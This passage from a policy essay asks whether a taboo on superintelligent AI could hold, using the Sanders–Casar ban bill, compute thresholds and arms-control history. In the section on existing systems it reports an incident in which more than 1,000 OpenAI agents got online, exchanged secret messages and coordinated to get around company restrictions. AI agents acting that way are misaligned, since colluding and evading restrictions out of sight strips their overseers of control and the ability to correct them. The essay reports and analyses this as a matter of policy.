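The wording of the bill's comparison with humans changed during drafting. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary that Sanders and Casar issued on 3 September, covered systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, as well as systems that someone could easily modify to do so. On the same day, OpenAI released a model called Astra. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said Astra might be powerful enough to count as artificial general intelligence, which usually means AI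 that equals people at most intellectual work, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). If Astra does count, the early wording would have outlawed it, while the later wording might not have.

Any comparison with humans also depends on which humans and which tasks. Most adults can't read an X-ray, translate Finnish or prove a theorem, so an AI system could beat the average person in most fields long before it beat the specialists in each. The definition based on disempowering humanity is closer to what people fear, but nobody can safely test whether a system meets it. Evaluators can measure some of the abilities involved, such as breaking into computers or deceiving people, but they then have to guess whether those abilities together would be enough to disempower humanity.

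The word "superintelligence" is itself hard to stigmatize when the president uses it for something he wants his country to win. Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that President Trump, who prefers to call all AI superintelligence, told the UN General Assembly that week that "whoever wins superintelligence wins".

The sponsors seem to have foreseen that superintelligence would be hard to recognize in time, because the bill also bans "superintelligence precursor characteristics". A critical article by Del Schlangen in Reason, a libertarian magazine, quotes the definition, which covers any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence. The bill lists six, including the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research, to hack into computers, to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify the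 system's own functions. Nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system that displays any of them, even for a company's internal use.

Thiodiglycol is an ingredient of both mustard gas and ballpoint ink. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets factories make it for ink, in quantities that fit that purpose, but not for weapons. The bill's test for AI is the trait itself, regardless of purpose. This test is simpler to state, but it covers both a security firm that uses a model to find holes in its own network and a criminal who uses one to break into someone else's.

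The words "could lead to" make the ban much broader, as they did in the 1993 law on low-yield nuclear weapons. Better memory could lead to superintelligence, and so could a faster chip. If a court treated the six traits as a complete list, developers would at least know what to look for, but if it treated them as examples, almost any improvement might count. Congress tolerated a vague law on low-yield weapons for ten years partly because the law affected only a few government laboratories, whereas an AI law with the same wording would affect a large industry.

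Individuals could spend up to twenty years in prison for violations, which the sponsors compare to the existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would be forcibly shut down and legally dissolved, according to Gizmodo, a penalty the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty". Gizmodo suggests that the law would make superintelligence as legally taboo as enriched uranium.

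Schlangen objects that the criminal penalties apply to reckless violations as well as intentional ones. In law, a reckless person knowingly takes an unjustified risk. Punishing recklessness makes sense for something this dangerous, but it fits awkwardly with a taboo, which works best when people can see themselves approaching the forbidden act. People who detonate a nuclear weapon know beforehand what it is, but AI developers often discover what a model can do only after training it. A team could begin a training run in good faith and learn three months later that its system has a forbidden trait.

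### Whether existing systems already break it

Schlangen's main criticism is that the bill would outlaw AI that companies already use. He cites the sponsors' press release, in which they said that today's models "can circumvent restrictions to hack into computers" and "can automate research to build smarter AI". Both abilities are on the list of precursors.

Measurements of AI research support his view, though they also show how hard it is to say when a company has automated that research. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as models had between March 2024 and October 2025. It attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research and development. Schlangen notes that people could argue over whether a doubling counts as "greatly" accelerating research, but the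 bill also covers systems that automate it.

Automation can happen gradually. For example, a hypothetical company's AI agents might complete 20% of the research tasks that staff give them in January, with that share rising by four percentage points a month.

No date in that year would stand out as the day the company automated its research. A law could set the limit at half of all such tasks, but the company would cross it in September, when the share reached 52%, without anyone there noticing anything unusual. The law would also have to specify which tasks count, how long they take a person and who judges success. Companies could argue about each of these, as they could about "some gas".

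Sanders and Casar might answer that the bill should cover some existing systems. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sanders' office, describes an incident, revealed in July 2026, in which more than 1,000 AI agents at OpenAI got onto the internet on their own. They exchanged tens of thousands of secret messages and worked together to get around the company's restrictions. OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice. If systems with these traits are already escaping control, a law that exempted them would be a poor one. The planned Department of Artificial Intelligence would also supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, so a company might be able to alter a forbidden model instead of destroying it.

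The sponsors also argue that they are holding companies to their own promises. Anthropic said in 2023 that it would pause scaling its models or delay releasing them if the technology outpaced its safeguards. Meta and OpenAI later made similar commitments to stop development, and the sponsors say that none of the three has done anything meaningful to honour them. These promises suggest that the companies once thought they could recognize a point at which to stop. But that point depended on their safeguards, so a company can keep moving it by announcing better ones.

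Some of the people who would have to obey the law support it. According to Cappelletti, Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said that superintelligence could go extremely right or extremely wrong and that "we shouldn't be playing such games". Researchers like him could make a prohibition respectable inside the companies, whatever its wording.

The criticism still weakens the bill as the basis for a taboo. Diplomats at The Hague could easily forbid gas shells because no army had any. Supporters of a ban on AI that can hack or speed up research would have to start by telling companies that they are already doing something unthinkable. Most companies would dispute the definition or point to the benefits, as the technology policy think tank ITIF (2026) does. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, praised the sponsors for taking superintelligence seriously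 but called for "a more measured approach", according to Roll Call.

In November Casar proposed a "skinny bill" to ban only recursive self-improvement, and thought some Republicans might support it. A single prohibition would be easier to remember than six precursors. But when an interviewer asked how it would work, he referred to the larger bill, which uses the term "recursive self-improvement" once and doesn't define it.

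### Four candidate lines

A line that could support a taboo should have a clear name, and outsiders should be able to see when someone crosses it. It should also stay in the same place as technology improves, and it helps if nobody has crossed it yet. The table scores a nuclear attack and three possible lines for AI on these four points.

| Line | Can people name it? | Can outsiders observe a crossing? | Does it stay stable as technology improves? | Is it still uncrossed? |
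|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear detonation in war | yes | yes | yes, with political effort | crossed twice in 1945, not since |
| Training a model with 10^25 operations or more | yes, as a number | partly | no | no |
| Automated AI research | partly | hardly, from outside the company | partly | partly crossed |
| Superintelligence | the word, but not the test | perhaps only afterwards | partly | yes, on a strict definition |

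The nuclear case is an imperfect example, because the United States used nuclear weapons before there was a taboo against them. It shows that people can begin to treat an act as forbidden after someone has committed it, provided that they survive and the act remains rare. This precedent may help with automated research, where companies have gone part of the way and could still stop. It offers little reassurance about superintelligence if Miotti and Browne are right that nobody could control it.

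One advantage of superintelligence over the other AI lines is that nobody has built it, in the strict sense of AI that far exceeds people in nearly all fields. Roll Call still described it as theoretical in September 2026. A company that refused to build it would not be giving up an existing product. But the Sanders bill uses a looser definition, which requires only that a system beat humans in most domains, and people could already disagree about whether someone has crossed that line.

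Compute is the easiest of the three to write into law. The bill calls a system "advanced" if its training took 10^25 or more arithmetic operations, and would pause work on such systems until the new department was fully staffed and had set clear rules. After that, a company would need a charter to build or sell them. European law uses the same number to identify the models with the greatest risks, while California uses 10^26. Schelling found that people often coordinate on round numbers, and both thresholds are powers of ten. But people are less likely to feel that something terrible happens when a system reaches such a threshold, especially when another government has chosen a different one.

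By the estimate of Epoch AI, a research group, more than thirty models had already passed 10^25 operations by mid-2025. A government could respond by choosing a higher number, but it would then have to keep changing it as methods improve. Suppose that better methods cut the compute needed for a given ability by a factor of *a* each year. To keep the same ability out of reach after *t* years, the limit has to fall to

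10^25 / *a*^*t*

Epoch AI estimates that *a* is close to 3 for language models. At that rate, the limit would have to be 243 times lower after five years, or about 4 × 10^22 operations. If it stayed at 10^25, a developer just below the limit could then build a model as capable as one that takes about 2.4 × 10^27 operations today. Regulators would have to keep lowering the limit, and each time it would apply to more companies and universities that had previously been within the law.

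Gizmodo's comparison with enriched uranium is instructive here. Enriched uranium is not taboo, since most power reactors run on it at 3% to 5%. Inspectors treat uranium as highly enriched once it reaches 20%, a number that has lasted for decades although the percentages on either side of it are nearly the same. It has lasted because nobody can invent a cleverer way for uranium atoms to split, so 20% means the same today as it did in 1970. Clever engineers change what 10^25 operations can produce every year. (How inspectors could count the operations at all is a separate problem.)

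Sanders has also proposed a ban whose violations would be easy to see. Noor, in *Bernie Sanders and AOC introduce bill to pause building of new datacenters*, describes an earlier plan by Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez for a moratorium on the construction of AI data centers. But the plan would stop a new data center meant for processing hospital records with AI, while leaving existing ones free to train more dangerous models. Because it doesn't separate dangerous work from harmless work, the moratorium is better suited to gaining time than to teaching people what to find abhorrent.

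A taboo might still form around a line that is a matter of degree. Drunk driving carries a strong stigma in many countries, although blood alcohol rises continuously and the law has to pick a number. American states once commonly presumed that a driver was drunk at 0.15%. By 2004 every state had adopted 0.08%, and Utah has since lowered its limit to 0.05%. The stigma survived these changes because it attaches to the drunk driver, and the police use the number only to decide when to make an arrest. If people came to feel the same way about building AI that nobody can control, regulators could lower a compute limit without confusing anyone about what was wrong. But people could recognize a drunk long before they could measure blood alcohol, whereas legislators already have a number for AI and are still trying to identify what it is supposed to measure.

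### Weapons that choose their own targets

Governments have also tried to set narrower limits on military AI. The longest attempt concerns autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human decisions. Chesterman traces the campaign against them to the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, founded in 2009, and to a UN special rapporteur's call for a moratorium in 2013. Governments began to discuss the weapons in Geneva in 2014. By the end of 2025 they had not agreed on a treaty, even though 166 states had voted for further talks in the UN General Assembly in December 2024, with only Belarus, North Korea and Russia voting against.

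Most of these governments say that humans should stay in control, but they disagree about what control requires. A soldier may pick each target herself, approve targets that a machine proposes, or watch the machine and intervene if it makes a mistake. Or she may choose only an area and a time, and let the machine attack whatever matches a description. Many campaigners want a treaty to require "meaningful human control". The United States prefers "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and what is appropriate can vary with the weapon and the battle.

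In 2018 China supported a ban on using fully autonomous weapons, but defined them so narrowly that the ban would cover hardly any weapon a general would want. Under its definition, a weapon had to be lethal, work without any human intervention, be impossible to switch off, kill indiscriminately and learn beyond what humans expected. A broader ban on every weapon that can fire by itself would prohibit a defence that navies have long regarded as ordinary. They have relied since about 1980 on the Phalanx gun, which can detect and shoot down incoming missiles without waiting for a sailor's command.

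The war in Ukraine has made agreement harder. A drone that can finish an attack on its own still works after the enemy jams its radio link, so autonomy gives a large and immediate advantage there. Chesterman observes that many governments have quietly tolerated Ukraine's use of autonomous weapons because they sympathize with its defence against Russia. When states excuse the use of a weapon out of sympathy for the user, a taboo on the weapon itself has little chance to form.

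### Who decides to launch

On 16 November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima, Peru, and affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. It was the first time the two countries had said so together. The statement was not a treaty, and it did not provide for inspections.

Biden and Xi had a much easier task than the negotiators in Geneva. They did not need to define AI, autonomy or intelligence, because everyone already knew what a decision to launch was and roughly who could make it. Only the two of them had to agree, and neither had to give up a weapon. AI that made nuclear launch decisions also had no civilian customers.

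They also had little reason to want what they were renouncing. A leader who hands the launch decision to a machine gives up the greatest power of his office and may lose his country to a software error. Even the Soviet Union, which considered a fully automatic system for retaliating if its leaders were dead, left the final decision to officers in a bunker when it built Perimeter in the 1980s. In the inequality, *g* was close to zero or below it for both presidents, so we can learn little from the statement about how either would behave if he were giving up an advantage. The governments arguing about autonomous weapons, by contrast, expect to use them.

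The line is also less clear than it sounds. Software may still warn a president of an attack, estimate its size and recommend a response, leaving him a few minutes to agree or refuse. A human would then make the decision, as the statement requires, but all his information about the attack might come from the software. The models that chose nuclear strikes so readily in Payne's simulated crises could advise a president without breaking the agreement.

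In the Lima statement, Biden and Xi gave up something they did not want, as the delegates at The Hague had in 1899. The Hague declaration became useful later because diplomats could claim that they were only reaffirming it. American and Chinese negotiators could use the Lima statement the same way if they wanted to keep AI out of warning systems or other weapons. It would be less useful in negotiations on superintelligence, because it covers who may launch a missile and does not limit what kind of AI anyone may build.

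## Whether large civilian benefits prevent stigma

Most restraint on AI would deprive people of something they want, although Biden and Xi could promise to keep machines out of nuclear launch decisions without taking anything from patients or customers. A common objection to an AI taboo is that people do not come to abhor what heals and enriches them, and that AI's benefits come from the same systems as its dangers. A country that holds back gives up cures as well as power, which raises *g* in the inequality. People who find chatbots helpful are also unlikely to find them disgusting, which keeps *s* low.

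Large civilian benefits do not always prevent stigma. Slavery made British planters rich and gave British families cheap sugar, but in the early 1790s several hundred thousand Britons stopped buying slave-grown sugar. In 1833 Parliament voted to abolish slavery in most of the empire and to pay the owners £20 million, about 40% of the government's annual spending. But the abolitionists could point to people who were already suffering, and former slaves such as Olaudah Equiano described that suffering from experience. Campaigners against superintelligence are asking people to give up benefits to prevent a harm that has no victims yet.

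### Nuclear weapons that yield gold

Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that works on AI safety, illustrated this temptation in an early 2023 interview with the podcast Bankless, published as *Full Transcript*. He recalled that Manhattan Project scientists had worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the nitrogen in the atmosphere, and had calculated that it almost certainly wouldn't. He compared AI to nuclear weapons that people could make out of laundry detergent. These weapons produce gold as people make them bigger, until one is big enough to set the whole sky on fire, and nobody can calculate how big that is.

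Yudkowsky said he usually used this analogy, so he may have thought of it earlier. Pollack (2023) was already paraphrasing the line about gold on 23 February, in his blog post *The Gods Themselves*.

The gold gives everyone a reason to build a bigger weapon, and without the calculation nobody can prove that the next one is too big. Success also misleads people about the risk. Suppose the fatal size is equally likely to be any of the next ten. Building the first carries a 10% risk. If the first eight are safe, the ninth carries a 50% risk, because only two sizes are left. By then people have received eight loads of gold without an accident, and they probably feel safer than when they began.

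One of the interviewers took the image to mean that the sky might ignite if everyone kept using ChatGPT to get gold. Yudkowsky replied that people could run ChatGPT any number of times without destroying the world, because it didn't get smarter with use, and that the danger came from the laboratories building something larger. His image is therefore an argument against building more powerful systems, and it leaves people free to keep benefiting from the existing ones.

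It also assumes that some size is fatal, which sceptics such as Kaplan doubt, but it describes the temptation well even if they are right.

### How much people already get from AI

Yudkowsky's interviewers thought that about 100 million people had tried ChatGPT. By October 2025, according to OpenAI, 800 million were using it every week.

Some of the medical benefits are well established. In a Swedish trial with more than 100,000 women, radiologists who used AI to read mammograms found 81% of the cancers at screening, compared with 74% when two radiologists read each scan in the usual way. Using AI cut their reading work by 44%. The researchers published the final results in January 2026. In biology, more than three million researchers have used AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, for which two of its developers won a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in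 Chemistry. By 2026, general-purpose models were proving mathematical theorems that specialists had failed to prove for decades.

People who worry about AI use it too. Dasdan (2026), in *The Tragedy of Productivity*, rates the governance of transformative AI as a worse coordination problem than climate change or nuclear weapons. He wrote the paper with help from three AI systems, and says in a footnote that this shows the pressure to adopt them.

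Americans have grown more concerned about AI even as its use has spread. In 2021, the Pew Research Center found that 37% of them were more concerned than excited about its growing role in daily life. By 2025, the figure was 50%. Large benefits can therefore coexist with growing unease. But unease is far from a taboo, and many of the same people would presumably still want AI to check their medical scans.

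### Chlorine in the waterworks

Chemical weapons were stigmatized even though some of the chemicals used in them also have peaceful uses. Sarin has almost none, but chlorine, the gas that German troops released at Ypres, is used to disinfect water and make plastics. The Trench's *What is a chemical weapon?* puts world production of chlorine at more than 55 million tonnes a year. Phosgene, which probably killed more soldiers in the First World War than any other gas, is now used to make mattress foam.

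American officers once tried to remove the stigma on war gases by finding civilian uses for them. *As Is Proper in Republican Form of Government* (Faith, 2010) describes how the army's Chemical Warfare Service came to believe that people disliked the gases partly because they had no real peacetime uses. Under General Amos Fries, its researchers tried to break up crow roosts with gas and mixed poisons into marine paint to keep barnacles off ships. In February 1921, a mustard gas device drove three robbers away from a bank safe in Utica, Michigan, and kept the police out of the building for a couple of hours. Fries predicted that gas would commonly protect safes within five years.

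Army doctors also noticed that workers in their chlorine plant had caught influenza less often than their colleagues, so they began treating colds and bronchitis with low doses of the gas. President Calvin Coolidge received the treatment. According to the Coolidge Foundation, the army treated more than 2,000 people in its chamber. Time's *Medicine* recounts that hopes faded when New York City's health department tried chlorine in its own clinics and reported discouraging results.

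Of these projects, only the insecticides were a clear success, and Faith finds that most of the public's distrust of chemical weapons survived. The episode is a weak test of whether benefits can remove a stigma, because most of the benefits turned out to be imaginary. But insect control was a real benefit, and Americans could welcome it without accepting gas as a weapon.

The negotiators of the Chemical Weapons Convention later wrote this distinction into law. Their rule, the general purpose criterion, forbids purposes instead of substances. Under Article II, any toxic chemical is a chemical weapon unless someone intends it for a permitted purpose. The Trench lists four permitted purposes:

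- industry, farming, research, medicine and other peaceful activities
- protection against chemical weapons
- military uses that do not depend on the chemical's toxicity
- law enforcement, including riot control

The type and quantity of the chemical must also suit the purpose, a condition that OPCW's *What is a Chemical Weapon?* calls the principle of consistency. The convention also lists particular chemicals, but these lists guide inspectors and do not define what counts as a weapon.

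A hypothetical waterworks that treats 100 million litres a day with two milligrams of chlorine per litre needs 200 kilograms of chlorine a day. Ten one-tonne cylinders would last fifty days, so both the type and the quantity make sense. Two of those cylinders would become chemical weapons as soon as the air force intended to drop them on a town, although the gas inside would be the same. If the waterworks ordered 1,000 cylinders, it would have enough for almost fourteen years, and the government would struggle to explain why. A drum of sarin in the storeroom would fail the test at any size, because sarin has no use in water treatment.

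A similar rule could cover a good deal of AI. In 2022 researchers at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small American company, reported that they had changed their drug-discovery software to reward toxic molecules instead of penalizing them. In less than six hours it proposed 40,000 molecules, including the nerve agent VX and some that looked deadlier. A rule against designing chemical weapons would let the company keep using the software to search for medicines, which a ban on the software would prevent.

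A purpose rule doesn't help with a system that might act on its own, because a company could intend to cure cancer and still build something that nobody can control. The principle of consistency may be more useful for such systems. A hospital that wants to read scans does not need a system that can also break into computers and design its own successor, just as a waterworks does not need sarin. Regulators could ask developers to justify a system's abilities by its purpose, whereas the Sanders bill would ban certain abilities regardless of purpose. However, while a chemical plant can choose not to make sarin, training a model to write better software may also make it better at breaking into software.

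### The bargain over the peaceful atom

Governments also decided early not to stigmatize everything nuclear. In 1946 *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, which advised the US government on controlling atomic energy, concluded that banning all forms of it would overwhelm any number of inspectors and "provide no security". According to the Science History Institute's *Atoms for Peace*, officials instead promoted civilian nuclear energy vigorously, and Walt Disney spoke of "our friend, the atom". RAND's *Perspective on Nuclear Energy* describes hopes for nuclear power as both an emotional counterweight to the fear of nuclear destruction and an inducement for countries to accept international controls.

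Article IV of the Non-Proliferation Treaty made that inducement part of a bargain. It recognizes every member's "inalienable right" to research, produce and use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes, as long as the member keeps its promises about weapons. It also commits members to share equipment, materials and scientific information as fully as possible. Under Article III, countries without nuclear weapons must accept inspections to check that they are not diverting nuclear material to bombs.

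In this bargain, civilian benefits gave countries a reason to accept restraint. An AI treaty could do the same by giving countries access to the best medical and scientific models if they agreed not to build superintelligence. This would most benefit countries that could not build such models themselves, and least benefit the United States and China.

A serious weakness of Article IV is that it protects much of the route to a bomb. A plant that enriches uranium for power stations can enrich it further for weapons. In 1974 India, which had not joined the treaty, set off a nuclear device with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. A country with a right to ever better AI for medicine might similarly end up close to the system an AI treaty was meant to prevent.

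### Harbours that nobody dug

India called its test a peaceful nuclear explosion when the phrase was still respectable. The United States had started Project Plowshare to develop such explosions in mid-1957, according to World Nuclear Association's *Peaceful Nuclear Explosions*. The project came close to excavating a harbour in Alaska, according to Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung's *Threshold Test Ban Treaty opened for signature*. A 1962 test in Nevada moved about 12 million tons of earth. The Soviet Union carried out roughly a hundred civil explosions, including one in 1966 that put out a gas-well fire in Uzbekistan that had burned for almost three years. Article V of the Non-Proliferation Treaty promised countries without nuclear weapons a share in the benefits.

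No country has set off a nuclear explosion for civil engineering since the 1980s. In his Nobel lecture, *An Astonishing Sixty Years*, Schelling (2005) says the decisive argument against these explosions was that they would accustom the world to nuclear explosions in general and so weaken the inhibition against nuclear weapons. His best evidence is a 1970s proposal to generate clean electricity by detonating tiny thermonuclear bombs in underground caverns and using the steam. Schelling saw American arms controllers and energy analysts dismiss it unanimously and "without argument", as if the objections were too obvious to mention. This closely resembles the unthinking refusal Tannenwald attributes to a true taboo.

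*Nuclear explosives for peaceful purposes* attributes the end of Plowshare to waning industry interest and public concern about the environment. Explosions released natural gas from rock, for example, but the gas was slightly radioactive and hard to sell. The US government also had a practical reason to want a test ban to cover civil explosions, since any of them could help weapons research.

Not every government shared the revulsion Schelling describes. The Acronym Institute reports that China demanded an exception for civil nuclear explosions during the test ban talks of the 1990s. UNIDIR's *Unfinished Business* recounts the compromise that negotiators reached in 1996. The treaty bans civil explosions but lets members raise the question again at a later conference, where any one member can keep the ban in place by objecting. The treaty has still not come into force, and the European Leadership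 Network (2025) considers renewed nuclear testing increasingly plausible.

Stigma therefore did block a promised benefit, most clearly in the case of the underground power plant, but the benefits were fairly easy to give up. Engineers could dig harbours with dredgers and make electricity from coal or in ordinary reactors. Nobody lost a relative because the United States decided against nuclear excavation. This makes the case a weaker precedent for AI, whose promised benefits include cures for diseases.

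### Whether nuclear power caught the stigma

Some supporters of nuclear power think the revulsion against bombs spread to reactors and did great harm. According to estimates used by Our World in Data, coal kills about 25 people per terawatt-hour of electricity, mostly through air pollution, while nuclear power kills about 0.03, including deaths from the accidents at Chernobyl and Fukushima. Germany nonetheless closed its last three reactors in April 2023 while still burning coal. In 2019 the economists Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha estimated that the German phase-out was causing about 1,100 extra deaths a year.

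It is hard to say how much of the reluctance to build nuclear reactors comes from the stigma of nuclear weapons. Chernobyl gave people a separate reason to fear reactors, and investors worry about the cost. Two new reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia cost about $35 billion, more than twice the original estimate, and started seven years late. Magnetic resonance imaging is a clearer case of the stigma spreading. Doctors first called it nuclear magnetic resonance imaging, but they dropped "nuclear" in the 1980s, largely because the word frightened patients, even though the scan involves no radioactivity.

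Still, nuclear power supplies about 9% of the world's electricity and roughly two-thirds of France's. It grew fastest in the 1970s and 1980s, when the taboo on using nuclear weapons was already well established. Most governments readily condemned nuclear weapons while building reactors. China, which has both, is now building around thirty more reactors.

This history raises two different worries about AI. If stigma stays on its target, as it mostly did with the bomb, companies can keep improving the underlying technology for peaceful purposes. If it spreads, as it may have done in Germany, people could lose tools that save lives. Miller's proposed backlash, which starts with job losses and deepfakes, seems especially likely to spread because people would learn to despise AI researchers in general. An AI tool for radiologists and a superintelligence project might both suffer, but the project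 would probably have more money to help it survive.

### Whether the benefits come without the danger

Supporters of a narrow prohibition think they can avoid this problem by exempting useful AI. The systems that read mammograms and predict protein shapes each do one kind of job, and neither could run a company or plan a cyberattack. A rule that forbade only more capable general models would also keep existing ones legal, so people could keep using them for homework and programming, and firms could still spend years finding new uses for them.

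People who argue that AI's benefits would prevent stigma often count everything the public gets from AI, but a ban on the next model would take away only what that model would have added. Suppose that existing models are worth 100 a year to the public and that each new annual generation would add 20. Under a ban on all AI, the public would lose 100 a year from the first day, while under a ban on new generations it would lose 20 in the first year. People would also keep what they already have, which should make the loss easier to accept.

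Such a ban would get harder to keep over time. With the same invented numbers, people in the second year are missing two generations of improvements, worth 40, and by the fifth year they are missing 100, as much as they get from all existing AI. A taboo has to last for decades, so it would need either to grow stronger each year or to rest on a belief that the missing models would have been worth little.

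Miller holds a version of that belief. He considers the benefits of narrow AI fairly clear, but thinks the "immense upside" of general AI is a matter of faith. He also argues that stigma changes how people see benefits, so a public that had learned to condemn general AI would no longer believe in its promised benefits. This would lower the perceived *g*, which answers part of the objection. But stigma works poorly against a benefit that people can check for themselves. It is harder to talk a recovered patient out of a treatment than it was to talk Coolidge's contemporaries out of inhaling chlorine.

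Opponents of separation reply that the largest benefits will come from the next general model. In 2024 Amodei predicted that powerful AI could compress fifty to a hundred years of progress in biology and medicine into five to ten. He meant systems that could do a biologist's whole job, from choosing the question to directing the experiments. Such a system could presumably also do much of an AI researcher's job, which is one of the abilities that worry people most.

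In cybersecurity, for example, Anthropic withheld Mythos because it could carry out cyberattacks, but a company repairing its software needs to find the same flaws as an attacker. Anthropic's later, scaled-back release shows that a developer can sometimes block dangerous requests while still offering the public many of a model's benefits. But the developer can do this only after building the more capable model, so the approach works for a rule about how models are used, not for one about their development.

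The case for separation is strongest where something other than intelligence limits progress. A new drug usually needs years of clinical trials because doctors have to see how patients respond over time, which a more capable model can't speed up. If such delays matter most, giving up the next model would postpone fewer cures than Amodei's prediction suggests. The case is weakest for illnesses like motor neurone disease, where existing tools have not produced a cure and nobody knows what to try. A family facing such an illness would have good reason to want the next model, whatever its risks to everyone else.

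A government that wanted the prohibition to last could fund specialized tools for the diseases people most hope superintelligence will cure. If those tools worked, giving up superintelligence would be more like giving up nuclear excavation when dredgers were available. If they failed, people could cite each patient who died waiting as a reason to break the ban.

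## Whether violations can be seen when progress is diffuse

A company that broke such a ban might do so without anyone outside noticing. This could weaken enforcement, because a penalty deters only when the chance of detection is high enough. It could also weaken internalized restraint. People who have internalized a rule keep it even when nobody is looking, but they acquire it partly by seeing how others react when someone breaks it. When governments condemned the gas attacks in Syria, they also reminded their own officers that armies do not use gas, which they could do only because the attacks had come to light.

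People also need some sign that others are complying. Dasdan cites the psychologist Robyn Dawes, who reviewed experiments on cooperation and concluded that people are more likely to cooperate if they have reason to believe that others will not defect. A government that thought building superintelligence was wrong could still build it if it suspected a rival of doing so in secret.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that holding back is worth 10 to a government if its rival also holds back, and −20 if the rival cheats. Building the system is worth 5 if the rival holds back, and −5 if both build. The best outcome for this government is that nobody builds. If *c* is its estimate of the chance that the rival is complying, it does better to hold back when

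10*c* − 20(1 − *c*) ≥ 5*c* − 5(1 − *c*)

or when *c* is at least 0.75. If it is only 60% sure of its rival, it will build a system that it wishes nobody had. Inspections that raised its confidence to 80% would change its decision, even if the inspectors never caught anyone.

### What outsiders would notice

A nuclear explosion is very hard to hide. North Korea's first test, in October 2006, was underground and yielded less than a kiloton, but seismic stations around the world recorded it. About two weeks later, a station in northern Canada picked up radioactive xenon from it. Gas attacks leave casualties, and chemists can find traces of the gas in soil and in survivors' blood.

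An AI training run produces a large file. During the run, the chips look the same as those used to answer customers' questions. Satellite photographs of a data center's cooling equipment give a rough idea of how much electricity it uses, but not of what the chips are calculating. Unlike a chemical attack, a training run leaves no casualties for doctors to examine. The public may not see the finished model for months, or ever if the company keeps it for its own use.

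The comparison is a little unfair, because it compares the use of one technology with the development of another. Governments have hidden the development of nuclear weapons too. Iraq concealed much of its bomb programme from international inspectors until it lost the Gulf War in 1991. But a taboo on developing superintelligence would depend on someone finding hidden laboratories, which the nuclear taboo never did because it covers only use.

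### Catching cheats without giving away secrets

Inspectors could learn much more from inside a facility, but a government that lets them in also exposes its secrets. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) argues that two features of a technology determine how bad this trade-off is.

They call the first feature distinguishability, meaning how easily an observer can tell military uses from civilian ones. Battleships are easy to distinguish because they have heavy guns and armour that no cargo ship needs. Distinguishability is low when both uses need the same equipment, or when an owner can quickly convert equipment from one use to the other. The second feature is integration, meaning how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. Inspectors have to look more closely when distinguishability is low, and the more integrated the technology is, the more a closer look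 reveals information unrelated to the agreement. Vaynman and Volpe expect arms control to fail for technologies with both problems, which they place in a "dead zone".

Anti-satellite weapons are their main example. By the 1970s, a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also sabotage it. The Soviet Union wanted the American Space Shuttle on the list of banned weapons, and the Americans could not find a way to prove it was harmless. Inspections might have settled the matter, but by then armed forces and many businesses relied on satellites. The Reagan administration told Congress in 1984 that disclosing information about satellites could create "an unacceptable risk". Three rounds of talks failed between 1978 and 1989.

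Civilian and military uses of nuclear technology are just as hard to tell apart, since the same plant can enrich uranium for power stations or for bombs. But the technology has few other uses, so inspecting the plant reveals little about the country's tanks or aircraft. Vaynman and Volpe think this is why so many governments accepted intrusive inspections under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The table gives their ratings for the most relevant technologies.

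| Technology | Distinguishability | Military integration | Civilian integration | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | low | low | low | treaty with intrusive inspections |
| Chemical | low | low | high | treaty with intrusive inspections |
| Biological, since 1953 | low | low | high | treaty without verification |
| AI (a forecast) | low | high | high | they expect controls on military AI to fail |

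The chemical and biological rows have identical ratings, yet only the chemical treaty has inspectors. Vaynman and Volpe put chemical weapons outside the dead zone because armies gave them a narrow role, but armies gave biological weapons a narrow role too, so something else must explain the difference. One likely explanation is that inspectors can keep track of nerve agent, which an army needs by the tonne, but not of bacteria, which a laboratory can regrow from a single vial. The theory therefore leaves more room for an AI agreement than the label "dead zone" suggests, and Vaynman and Volpe claim only that technology constrains governments, all else being equal.

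The theory also concerns the line between military and civilian uses, while a ban on superintelligence would apply to both. Inspectors would only have to work out how capable a system was, not what it was for. But they would need access to the system to do that, and its owner would worry about what else they might learn.

A company has already limited what a friendly evaluator could publish. Anthropic gave METR unusual access for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but kept the right to redact anything that was not public. It redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its overall conclusions about risk and a list of the kinds of evidence it could not discuss. Anthropic said it was removing information "that could accelerate other AI developers". If that is true, openness about AI carries a risk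 that openness about warheads mostly does not, because a report detailed enough to prove that a company is holding back might help its competitors go faster.

Vaynman and Volpe suggest that governments regulate how people use such technologies instead of limiting what they build. They admit that governments could then respond only after the damage was done. This may be tolerable for cyberattacks, but people who fear superintelligence think the first serious violation could leave no one able to respond.

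### Outsiders learned nine months late

Some measurements show how fast a company is progressing without revealing its methods. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), published the company's pretraining perplexity figures, which companies normally keep private, in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. During pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict text. Perplexity measures how uncertain it is about text it has not seen, so lower is better. A model with a perplexity of 4 is about as unsure as someone choosing among four equally likely continuations. Pachocki acknowledged that the figures would give competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position, but he thought shared safety standards were more urgent. In December, Jared Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's curve in return, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*.

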